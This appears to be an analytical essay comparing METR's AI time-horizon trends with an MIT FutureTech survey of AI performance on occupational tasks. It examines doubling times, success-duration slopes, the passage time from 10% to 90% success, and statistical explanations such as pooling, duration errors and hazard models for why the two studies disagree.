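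In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the more creative tests.

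There has been some progress on designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the report that no design was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to METR's own staff. Faisal's article doesn't describe any model as having cleared the bar on work that depends heavily on judgement. The safest reading is that the best models are close to the pass mark but not reliably above it.

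The scoring of test designs is the part of METR's work most like the MIT survey, because people with experience of the job judge the results. But it covers only one kind of work at one organisation, and it doesn't provide a measure of growth like the 3.6-month doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### What a time horizon does not mean

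In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote for METR that many people overstate how precise time horizons are and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. Several of the mistakes he describes come from treating a time horizon as a general property of a model. METR's figures mostly cover software and research tasks. A follow-up study found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

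In some kinds of work, task length may not predict success at all. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate. Price should be a decent indicator of the hours involved, and Kwa writes that he still does not know why there was no correlation. Although the jobs are in software, the result looks more like the nearly flat curve in the MIT survey than like METR's curve.

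A company may not be able to hand over all its tasks of up to four hours to a model with a four-hour time horizon. That horizon marks a 50% success rate, which is far too low when mistakes are costly or hard to spot, and Kwa thinks that some tasks are worth automating only above 98%. METR cannot measure horizons at such high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each duration, nearly all of them free of faults. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%.

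Doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI takes over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes a person longer to fix. For tasks that last months, it is unclear what a time horizon would mean, because people usually do such work together, with feedback from managers and colleagues, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

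A task's duration also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took an employee less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts, which is surprising if it counts as a five-minute task but was to be expected of models of that time if it counts as a task of an hour and a half. In general, the models' success rates agreed better with the contractors' times, so METR's time horizons probably describe the work of a capable newcomer more than that of an experienced employee.

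### Criticism of the tasks and the timed people

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can't learn much about AI progress from METR's results because its tasks are too unrealistic and the people it timed were too few and too unusual. Kwa answers similar criticisms in an article that doesn't name Witkin, and the original paper had already addressed some of them.

Kwa and colleagues agree that their tasks differ from real work. Software scores every task, nobody else is involved, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. They rated the "messiness" of tasks that take a minute or longer, using 16 such factors. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the main result. Kwa and colleagues reply that models perform worse on messier tasks of the same length,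 but that success rates improved at a similar pace on both halves.

Witkin's argument is a strong criticism of the level of the time horizon and a weaker one of the trend, although even METR's messier tasks are fairly tidy compared with most workplace tasks.

He also objects that models may have memorised some answers, since about a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions that they may have seen in training. The solutions to the five problems from METR's own software were not public, and the models' success on those problems was consistent with the contractors' times. This is a partial check, but five problems are too few to settle the question.

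Witkin calculates that METR timed about three successful human attempts per HCAST task, many by the same people. METR's employees recruited most of these people through their professional networks. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly paid more, although they could also earn bonuses for finishing quickly.

Kwa acknowledges that there are few timings per task and that top engineers would be faster, but says this hardly affects the trend. When the researchers added random errors to the durations, the results barely changed, because the tasks range over a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. Under the formula, if everyone METR timed was twice as slow as a typical engineer, every duration and time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the slope and the doubling time would stay the same. However, three attempts per task are too few to rule out that people were slow only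 on the long tasks, which would make the curve look flatter and the doubling time look shorter than they are.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay, makes a more fundamental version of the realism objection, arguing that tests of this type favour AI by design. If a program can check a task, developers can also train models on tasks like it, so models will tend to be unusually good at whatever is easy to measure. Kwa largely accepts this, writing that it is hard to make gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance. In the comments under the essay, one of his co-authors cited the paper's checks on messier tasks and on METR's own software, but the essay's author considered those checks too narrow.

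OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a more direct comparison by estimating how often agents succeed at tasks from the company's own researchers. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% time horizon on this work is therefore less than four hours and probably closer to two, compared with about a work week on METR's updated suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

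The same data lend some support to METR's steep curve. In October, success on OpenAI's tasks fell from 46% to 35% when task length doubled, a slope of about −1.5. In March the slope was about −2.3. Both slopes are within the range of METR's models and much steeper than the MIT survey's −0.27, so the steepness is unlikely to come only from artificial tasks. Success at a fixed task length also rose faster than in the survey, where it rose roughly 11 percentage points in fifteen months.

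This evidence is rough. OpenAI estimated both the durations and the success rates, and success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. If the longer tasks involve more of the difficult kinds of work, length alone has less effect than these slopes suggest.

### Does METR claim that progress is abrupt?

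METR's central claim is that time horizons grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend to estimate that AI would reach a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) in mid-2029, a forecast that relies on progress being regular. In his later article, Kwa wrote that this extrapolation and the doubling time were the paper's most important results, and that the time horizon of any particular model mattered less.

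The researchers discuss ways the trend could speed up. AI might take over part of AI research and so accelerate its own development. Also, an AI that could do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and growth would have to become faster than exponential to reach that point. Kwa finds this a good argument but writes that there is little data on how strong the effect would be. In one forecasting model, different assumptions about the effect move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

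METR has since looked for such an acceleration at Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that METR concluded AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders can hardly check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

All of these claims are about how fast the time horizon grows. MIT FutureTech interprets them to mean that AI goes suddenly from failing at a task to succeeding at it, which none of them claims. Its interpretation has some basis, because a steep curve that moves quickly towards longer tasks implies fast gains at any given length.

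## Why a fast doubling time can go with slow change on each task

A success–duration curve that includes release dates gives the size of those gains. The MIT survey shows a shorter doubling time than METR's tests, but success on tasks of any given length rises several times more slowly in the survey.

### Two speeds from one formula

The formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to frontier models has this general form:

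log-odds of success = *a* + *d* · (release date) + *b* · log10(duration)

Here *d* is the yearly gain and *b* is the slope. At a model's time horizon, the right-hand side equals the log-odds of the chosen success rate. For models released a year later, the right-hand side is higher by *d*. To bring it back to the same value, log10(duration) must grow by *d*/|*b*|, where |*b*| is the slope without its minus sign. One doubling adds log10(2), about 0.301, to log10(duration), so:

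doubling time = |*b*| · log10(2) / *d*

Now keep the duration fixed. Going from 10% to 90% success takes log-odds from −ln(9) to ln(9), a rise of 4.39, and they rise by *d* each year:

passage time = 2 · ln(9) / *d*

If two series of models gain the same log-odds of success each year, they take equally long to go from 10% to 90% success on one-hour tasks, however steeply their success rates fall with task length. But the series whose success rates fall more gradually will have a much shorter doubling time.

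METR publishes doubling times rather than yearly gains, so we need the slope to calculate *d* for its models. Combining the two formulas gives a passage time of 14.6/|*b*| doublings, which is about 7 doublings at a slope of −2 and about 47 at the MIT survey's slope of −0.31.

Mertens and colleagues show how the formula could arise if each task contains a chain of steps that must all go right, and a task that takes ten times as long has 10^γ times as many steps. The typical distance a model gets along such a chain before its first fatal error grows by a factor of 10^ρ each year, and σ measures how widely the distance varies from case to case. The slope is then −γ/σ and the yearly gain is ρ/σ, so the formulas above give a doubling time of 0.301 · γ/ρ and a passage time of 4.39 · σ/ρ. σ cancels out of the doubling time, but the passage time is proportional to it.

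For example, if γ and ρ are both 1, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months whatever the value of σ. But raising σ from 0.5 to 3 flattens the slope from −2 to −0.33 and lengthens the passage time from 2.2 to 13 years.

Tasks of the same length differ in other ways that affect whether a model succeeds, so the passage time for tasks of a given length could be ten years even if each task switches from failure to success within a year or two.

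### The MIT survey in both measures

For frontier models in the MIT survey, the fitted values are 0.438 for *a*, 0.411 for *d* and −0.308 for *b*. Mertens and colleagues do not state the unit of duration next to these numbers. Measuring duration in minutes reproduces their published success rate of about 60% on 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024, while measuring it in hours would give 72%.

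The doubling time is 0.308 × 0.301 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months, which matches the reported figure. The passage time is 4.39 / 0.411 = 10.7 years.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the fitted 50% time horizon grew from about 30 hours to about 1,400 hours, or more than eight months of full-time work. Over the same fifteen months, the success rate on 30-hour tasks rose from 50% to 63%. The 1,400-hour figure is far outside the data, since 99% of the survey's task durations were no longer than about 120 hours.

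This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to describe speed by the change in success rates. For tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, they report that the success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

Raising the pass mark can make progress look faster by one measure and slower by the other. If an answer must score 9 to succeed, meaning it is better than an average worker's, the doubling time falls from 2.7 to 1.6 months, but the time for the failure rate to halve rises from 3.2 to 4.5 years. Mertens and colleagues describe progress at the higher pass marks as "even faster", which is true only of the doubling times.

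Yearly gains in percentage points shrink near 100% even when the yearly gain in log-odds is constant. In the survey's formula, success rises by about 10 points a year at 50% but by less than 4 at 90%, so smaller gains near the top do not necessarily mean that models are improving more slowly. Measuring the yearly gain in log-odds avoids this problem, but most readers need a figure like 0.4 log-odds converted into percentages to understand it.

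### METR's results in the same terms

The calculation that gave Claude Opus 4.5 a slope of −1.35 works for any METR model with published 50% and 80% horizons. With ln(4) as the log-odds at 80% success, it is:

|*b*| = ln(4) / log10(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the online forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for two earlier models. GPT-5's horizons of 137 and 25 minutes give a slope of −1.88, and o3's of 92 and 20 minutes give −2.09. The two horizons used to calculate a slope must come from the same task suite, because METR's estimates changed somewhat when it enlarged the suite.

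METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which is close to four months. With a four-month doubling time, Opus 4.5's slope gives a yearly gain of 1.22 and a passage time of 3.6 years.

For METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, the table uses the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. Calculating a slope from the update's horizon of about a work week would also require a matching 80% horizon, so the table uses the slopes of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 instead. The work-week figure is not used in the calculation, because the passage time depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on how long it is.

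The yearly gains for METR and all the passage times are arithmetic from published figures, not results that either group reports.

| | Slope | Doubling time | Yearly gain | From 10% to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, frontier models | −0.31 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 10.7 years |
| METR, slope of Opus 4.5 | −1.35 | 4 months | 1.22 | 3.6 years |
| METR, slope of GPT-5 | −1.88 | 4 months | 1.69 | 2.6 years |
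| METR, slope of o3 | −2.09 | 4 months | 1.89 | 2.3 years |
| METR, November 2026, slope of Opus 4.5 | −1.35 | 3.6 months | 1.35 | 3.3 years |
| METR, November 2026, slope of GPT-5 | −1.88 | 3.6 months | 1.88 | 2.3 years |

Comparing the horizons of an older and a newer model gives a rough check that does not rely on a doubling time. Lee lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With a slope of −2, GPT-4 would succeed on 10% of 50-minute tasks and Opus 4.6 on 91%. Using the slope of Opus 4.5 instead would lower the figure for Opus 4.6 to 83%. Success on these tasks therefore went from rare to fairly routine in just under three years, which agrees well with the table, even allowing for the wide error margin on Opus 4.6.

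OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks give the yearly gain directly, because they track tasks of a fixed length. On tasks of two to four hours, the rise from 23% to 46% over seven months is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds, or 1.8 a year. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rise from 13% to 35% is a gain of 2.2 a year. If those rates continued, the passage times would be 2.4 and 2.0 years.

Measured by yearly gain, progress is three to five times as fast in METR's tests as in the MIT survey, although the doubling time in METR's tests is longer. Every passage in the table takes much longer than a year. For a passage to take only one year, the time horizon would have to double about every 1.6 months at a slope of −2, and faster still on a flatter curve. The table does fit the phrase "in just a few years", which MIT FutureTech used in its announcement to describe the view it opposes.

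### How a few points of score become a doubling

A small rise in success can also become a large rise in the time horizon within METR's own data. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay, argues that the horizon may add little information to an ordinary test score. A reader commenting on the essay points out that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on average across METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's, though its average score is only five points higher than GPT-5's and nine points higher than o3's.

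A fast doubling time can go with slow change on each task mostly because the tasks vary so much in length. METR's original tasks take a person from one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a model that doubled its horizon would gain about one seventeenth of the total score, or six percentage points. For models with horizons of several hours, the gain is closer to five points, because some of their improvement is on tasks longer than any in the suite. METR's curves are steep enough that their exact slope hardly affects these estimates.

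The essay recovered METR's exponential trend using only the models' average scores, not their results on individual tasks, and the same slope for every model. It concluded that the trend follows almost automatically from the formula. A METR researcher, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different kind of curve and still found an exponential trend. The researcher attributed the trend to the logarithmic spread of METR's task lengths and a roughly steady rise in models' average scores.

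This explanation seems right, and it makes the trend less mysterious. The trend is still meaningful, because the time horizon would have stopped growing if average scores had stopped rising. But a steady rise in the average score and an exponential rise in the horizon describe the same results, so the exponential growth is not evidence of abrupt improvement. An average score also can't determine a passage time, because the same average is compatible with both a steep curve and a flat one.

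The conversion also makes the horizon sensitive to results on a few tasks. According to the essay, only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range that contained frontier models' 50% horizons for most of 2025. One or two more successes on those tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

Naam describes a similar rule of thumb for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI models' capability. Among the models that METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. He calculates that horizons estimated from the index are 33 times as long as the tasks on which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success in the company's own research, a gap of five doublings. If the agents' horizon at work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the present index-based estimate in about a year and a half, but Naam finds that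 it is growing much more slowly.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

Both formulas assume that the slope stays constant as models improve, so that every task length has the same yearly gain. Mertens and colleagues found no clear change of slope in their data. METR's estimates fit the assumption less well. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, but the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. On the fitted curves, success rose from 26% to 50% on tasks of just under five hours, but only from 73% to 79% on half-hour tasks. Because gains vary this much with task length, a single passage time for all tasks is at best an average.

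OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of success rate can matter. We can draw one line through the results for its two groups of tasks in March and another through those in October, placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of roughly a year and a half. This calculation is crude because the 80% horizons are well below the shortest tasks it uses. But it agrees with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80%, and it shows that the 80% horizon can grow slowly while the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubles.

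A bend in the curve complicates the doubling time more than the passage time. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so no single doubling time describes progress along the whole curve. But a particular task's difficulty stays the same wherever the task lies on the curve, so its log-odds still rise by *d* a year and its passage time is still 4.39/*d*.

Some errors in measuring how long people take on tasks cancel in the same way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to account for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. Lengthening a model's 50% and 80% horizons by the same percentage doesn't change their ratio, so it doesn't change the slope.

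The reanalysis could not test whether METR timed more capable people on its harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This could change the doubling time, but if it compressed durations evenly on a logarithmic scale, it would change the slope in the same proportion. The passage time would then stay the same, because how long a person takes does not affect how quickly a model's success rate on a task rises.

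The pass marks matter more. If one study's pass mark is simply stricter than the other's, its curve is lower, but the yearly gain can be the same. However, if some of the workers' judgements had little to do with the quality of the answers, both the slope and the yearly gain would come out too small. The doubling time might then look about right while the passage time was far too long, which could explain some of the difference between 10.7 years and two or three years.

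Even within the observed range, a fitted curve can be wrong about particular task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but failed every task of two to four hours. Because a single smooth curve had to fit both results, the model's estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The essay counts only six tasks in the longer group, most of them cybersecurity contests, so the failures may reflect the subject more than the length.

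The 10.7-year figure requires the most extrapolation. Fitted success rates for frontier models in the MIT survey run from 44% on five-day tasks in early 2024 to about 78% on six-minute tasks in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers never observed a success rate of 10% or 90% at any common task length, and their trend for frontier models covers only six quarters. It is safer to compare one year of progress on tasks that models complete half the time. At the pace in the MIT survey, success on those tasks rises to 60%. With METR's slopes and a four-month doubling time, it rises to between 77% and 87%.

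## Why success falls steeply with task length in one study and gently in the other

The MIT survey's success–duration curve has a slope of −0.27, a quarter of the −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues got from METR's data. If this gap comes only from how the two groups chose tasks, measured durations and fitted curves, both studies could be measuring the same kind of progress. But if it comes from differences in the work itself, AI may improve abruptly in some jobs and gradually in others.

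### Very short tasks

METR's suite includes tasks that take a person a few seconds, and recent models almost never fail them. The survey has almost no comparable tasks. These very short tasks raise the short end of METR's curve towards 100% and could make the whole curve steeper.

Mertens and colleagues checked this by removing the shortest tasks from METR's data. The slope went from −1.08 to −0.99, which closes about a ninth of the gap between the two studies' slopes. They mention the check only briefly and don't say which tasks they removed.

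Nguyen and Fithian provide a second reason to doubt this explanation. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Most of the survey's cases take longer than 30 minutes, where METR's tasks get steadily harder with length, so restricting both studies to the same durations would probably not make the slopes similar.

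People spent much of their time on METR's 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions, which may explain the flat stretch. In that range, a longer time may often mean longer instructions rather than a harder problem.

### Curves fitted to many models at once

Mertens and colleagues used one curve for all models in both sets of data. Pooling models in this way can flatten the curve. Suppose a weak model has a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes, a strong one has a horizon of 10 hours, and both have a slope of −2:

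| | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Strong model | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Average | 74% | 50% | 26% |

The average success rate falls from 74% to 26% as task duration grows a hundredfold. That is a slope of about −1.05 in log-odds per tenfold increase in duration, half as steep as either model's slope.

Pooling models flattens the curve more when the models are further apart in log-odds. In the survey, the newer models lead the older ones by less than 0.4, and the large models lead the small ones by a similar amount, so pooling has little effect. Mertens and colleagues confirmed this by fitting a separate curve to each of the 41 models. Few of these curves were steeper than the pooled one, and even those were much flatter than METR's. The researchers also adjusted for the workers' age, education and other characteristics, which gave a slope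 of −0.24. Adjusting for differences between models as well changed it only to −0.25.

The order of the answers mattered more. The slope was −0.36 in the first wave of the survey, when every worker saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and −0.24 in the later and much larger wave, when the order was random. So the survey's procedure can affect the slope, but even the steeper slope is only a third of METR's.

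METR's models, which include GPT-2 as well as o3, are much further apart, and pooling them flattens the curve considerably, as expected. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope for single models on METR's original suite as about 0.6 per doubling of task duration, or about −2.0 per tenfold increase. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public results and found slopes steeper than −2.3 for 15 of 32 models on the original suite, but for only one of 20 on the larger suite.

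Nguyen and Fithian also avoided the flattening with a formula that gives each model its own height but uses the same slope for all of them. On tasks left out of the fitting, this formula predicted success better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. METR's models therefore seem to differ mainly in how high their curves are, and the pooled −1.08 understates how steeply success falls for any single model.

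A fair comparison uses the slope for a single model, which is about −2.0 in METR's tests and about −0.25 in the survey. This is about an eightfold difference, but pooling models makes it look closer to fourfold.

### Errors in task duration

Random errors in estimated task duration also flatten a curve. If workers misjudge durations, some cases they estimate at ten hours really take one, and vice versa. Both groups then mix short and long cases, which brings their success rates closer together.

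The survey is more exposed to this problem than METR's tests. Only one worker estimated the duration of each case, so differences in how fast people work count as errors too. Almost all workers gave their estimate after reading the five AI answers, and a short answer might make a long job look shorter. But if this compressed the range of durations, it would make the curve steeper.

METR's durations aren't exact either. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Correcting for errors in METR's durations would make its curve steeper and widen the gap between the two studies.

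Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how large the survey's errors would have to be to produce the gentler slope. They assumed that the true slope was −1.08, added random errors to the survey's task durations, and fitted the curve again, 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when half of the durations were wrong by more than a factor of 5.5. They consider errors that large implausible.

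However, the simulation adds errors to the durations that workers reported, as if those were exact. If the reported durations already contain errors, the true ones vary less than the reported ones, and smaller errors are enough to blur them. A rough calculation, which is not in the study, shows how much this matters. It uses the standard formula for random errors:

fitted slope ≈ true slope × (variance of true durations / variance of reported durations)

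For errors in the reported durations to flatten a true slope of −1.08 to −0.27, they must make up three quarters of the variance in the logarithms of those durations. The middle 80% of reported durations run from half an hour to 25 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.66 in base-10 logarithms if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on that scale. The errors then have a standard deviation of about 0.57, and the median error is only about 2.4-fold. The simulation instead treats the reported spread as the true spread. Under that assumption, the same formula gives a median error of 5.9-fold, close to the simulated result.

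| Median error | Share of reported variance due to error | True slope | Range of the middle 80% of true durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.27 | 50-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 16% | −0.32 | 36-fold |
| 2-fold | 45% | −0.49 | 18-fold |
| 2.4-fold | 75% | −1.08 | 7-fold |
| 2.6-fold | 87% | −2.0 | 4-fold |

A 2.4-fold error is plausible when one person guesses how long a written case would take. But the last column, where errors make up three quarters of the variance, is hard to believe. It would mean that a case a worker put at five minutes, such as writing three restaurant bills, really takes over an hour on average, and that a case put at 40 hours takes about five and a half hours.

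The formula also assumes that the workers' estimates scatter around the true durations. Zhao distinguishes this from the opposite case, in which the true durations scatter around the estimates. This could happen if workers gave the usual time for a type of task and ignored what was special about the particular task. Such errors flatten a curve much less.

Mertens and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up better than the simulation behind it. Errors in the task durations could plausibly have halved the slope, so the true value might be nearer −0.5 than −0.27. But they are unlikely to explain the rest of the gap to −1.08, let alone −2.0.

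### What a week-long task requires of a model

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more. Most of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, have a definite right result, while the survey's tasks are open-ended. One wrong line can make a program fail every test, but a manager may accept a plan with one weak paragraph. Longer programs offer more chances for a fatal mistake, so success should fall faster with length on tasks like METR's.

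The subject of the work seems to have little effect on the slope, because computer and mathematical occupations have almost the same slope as the rest of the survey. However, OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers' tasks gave a slope similar to METR's. In both OpenAI's data and METR's, models work on a computer over many steps, whereas in the survey they write one answer.

The survey's appendix includes a case that a worker expected to take a week. A training specialist at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees has to design a nine-month leadership programme for promising junior staff. The budget is $150,000, participants can spend at most 10% of their time away from their jobs, and the staff work three shifts at two sites. The design must cover participant selection, the curriculum, mentoring, three temporary assignments, a final project, measurement of results, and risks.

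A specialist who spent a week on this case would probably ask managers which shifts can spare people, discuss the selection rules with the union, get prices from coaches and write much longer documents. A language model had to answer in at most 700 words. A good outline of that length may be all the case literally requires, since it ends by asking the specialist to describe the design. But a worker who accepts the outline is not necessarily accepting the equivalent of a week's work.

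A shorter example raises the same doubt. A tutor has to outline how to spend a 30-minute video call with a student who is revising an essay. The task duration is 30 minutes, the length of the call, but writing the outline could take more or less time.

If these examples are typical, the amount of work a model does hardly grows with task duration. The good answer to the restaurant bill case is a little over a hundred words long. An answer to the leadership programme case can be at most about seven times as long, although the task takes several hundred times as long. In METR's suite, by contrast, a model that attempts an eight-hour programming task has to deliver the finished program.

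Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit, if anything, made success fall more steeply with task length. If long tasks ideally need long answers, the limit lowers success mainly on those tasks. This is right if workers compared the answers with everything a week's work would produce. If they only considered whether an answer was good for its length, the limit turned long tasks into short ones and helped to flatten the curve.

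The survey can't separate these two effects, but researchers could by letting models write answers of any length for some of the cases, or by asking workers how long it would take them to write the answer itself. Until then, the flat curve is good evidence of how well models write short answers to questions from many jobs, but weaker evidence of whether they can do a week of someone's work.

### Slopes in other kinds of work

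Software is only one kind of work, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In 2025 it compared domains by applying its method to nine existing tests, or benchmarks, including science questions, competition mathematics, programming contests and operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR plots the slopes of the curves for several of these benchmarks, and they vary widely, although Mertens and colleagues write that the comparison doesn't report the curves' shapes.

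The slope is especially steep on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. METR suspects that the problems that take longer are also harder in other ways. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the slope seems to depend on the model. It is steep for GPT-4 Turbo but gentle for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gets nearly as many long questions right as short ones. Errors in the answer key are one possible cause, which METR wanted to investigate. A model that knows the material fails mainly on faulty questions, which aren't necessarily the long ones.

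Tests of video understanding come closest to the flat curve of the MIT survey. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a slope of roughly −0.5. METR ran a small OpenAI model on a second test, with 3,000 questions, and compared its success with the length of footage needed for each answer. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling, which could be due to chance and is less than half the drop in the survey.

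METR's explanation is that a question about a long video is usually no longer than a question about a short one, so answering it doesn't take many more steps. The same could be true of a 700-word answer to a week-long case. The comparison is imperfect because people can skip through a video, so its length doesn't measure how much time they need.

METR doesn't calculate time horizons when success falls too gently with task length. It requires a slope with a steepness of at least 0.25 per doubling of task length, or 0.83 per tenfold increase, and drops a benchmark if more than half of the models have a weaker slope. The survey's slope is only about 0.08 per doubling.

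| Tasks | Slope |
|---|---|
| METR's suite, average for single models | about −2.0 |
| METR's suite, one curve for all models | −1.08 |
| Weakest slope for which METR calculates a time horizon | −0.83 |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | about −0.5 |
| MIT survey, one curve for all models | −0.27 |
| MIT survey, tasks within the same occupation | −0.17 |

By METR's standard, then, the survey's tasks have no meaningful time horizon, and METR wouldn't report the quantity that doubles every 2.7 months. The video tests, which have fixed answers, also produce a flat curve, so flat curves aren't peculiar to the MIT survey or to human graders.

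Most of the other benchmarks can't show how common steep curves are, because METR often had only a model's overall score. A slope can't be estimated from that score alone, so METR assumed the slope from its own suite, 0.6 per doubling.

The survey's slope is even flatter within occupations than overall, so it isn't gentle because steep curves for different occupations were combined. Differences between tasks within an occupation could still explain it, since mixing different kinds of work can in principle flatten a curve, just as mixing models does.

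### Dependent steps

In Mertens and colleagues' model, longer tasks fail more often because they have more dependent steps, and a fatal error can occur at any of them. The slope of success against task duration is −γ/σ, where γ reflects how quickly the number of steps grows with duration and σ reflects how widely the distance to the first fatal error varies.

A flat curve can therefore mean that longer tasks have few additional dependent steps, or that the distance varies greatly. Mertens and colleagues interpret differences in slope mainly as differences in how the number of dependent steps grows with task length. Suppose that in METR's suite a task ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps, so γ is 1. The slope of −2.0 then gives a σ of 0.5. With the same σ, the survey's slope of −0.27 means that a task ten times as long has only about a third more dependent steps. This would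 make sense for a leadership programme, whose sections on mentoring and on measuring results don't depend much on each other.

If the survey's tasks also had ten times as many steps, σ would have to be 3.7. The distance to the first fatal error would then differ by a factor of more than a hundred million between cases at the lower and upper quartiles. That gap is implausibly large, so at least part of the explanation must be that longer tasks have few extra steps or that the workers' estimates measure duration poorly.

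### Constant and falling hazards

A simpler account has only one adjustable number for each model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life:

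success rate = 0.5^(duration / half-life)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 89% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. One explanation, given in Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

Mathematics problems with checkable answers fit this account fairly well. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems from a website where people compete to submit the correct number first. They measured difficulty by the times of the five fastest people. When they grouped the problems by human time, the constant-hazard formula accounted for 92% of the variation in a typical model's results. They warn that these problems often depend on one good idea more than on a long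 chain without errors, so a good fit does not prove that failures accumulate step by step.

A constant hazard implies a slope of about −2.8 between 80% and 50% success. The average for METR's models is flatter than that, and Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts another researcher's analysis that uses a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

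success rate = exp(−(duration / λ)^*k*)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. For METR's AI agents, *k* was about 0.6, which corresponds to a slope of about −1.9 near 50% success. For the people METR timed, *k* was about 0.37. If people and AI agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

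Ord notes that the logistic curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two differ greatly at high success rates, and the 99% time horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task AI can complete with 99% reliability.

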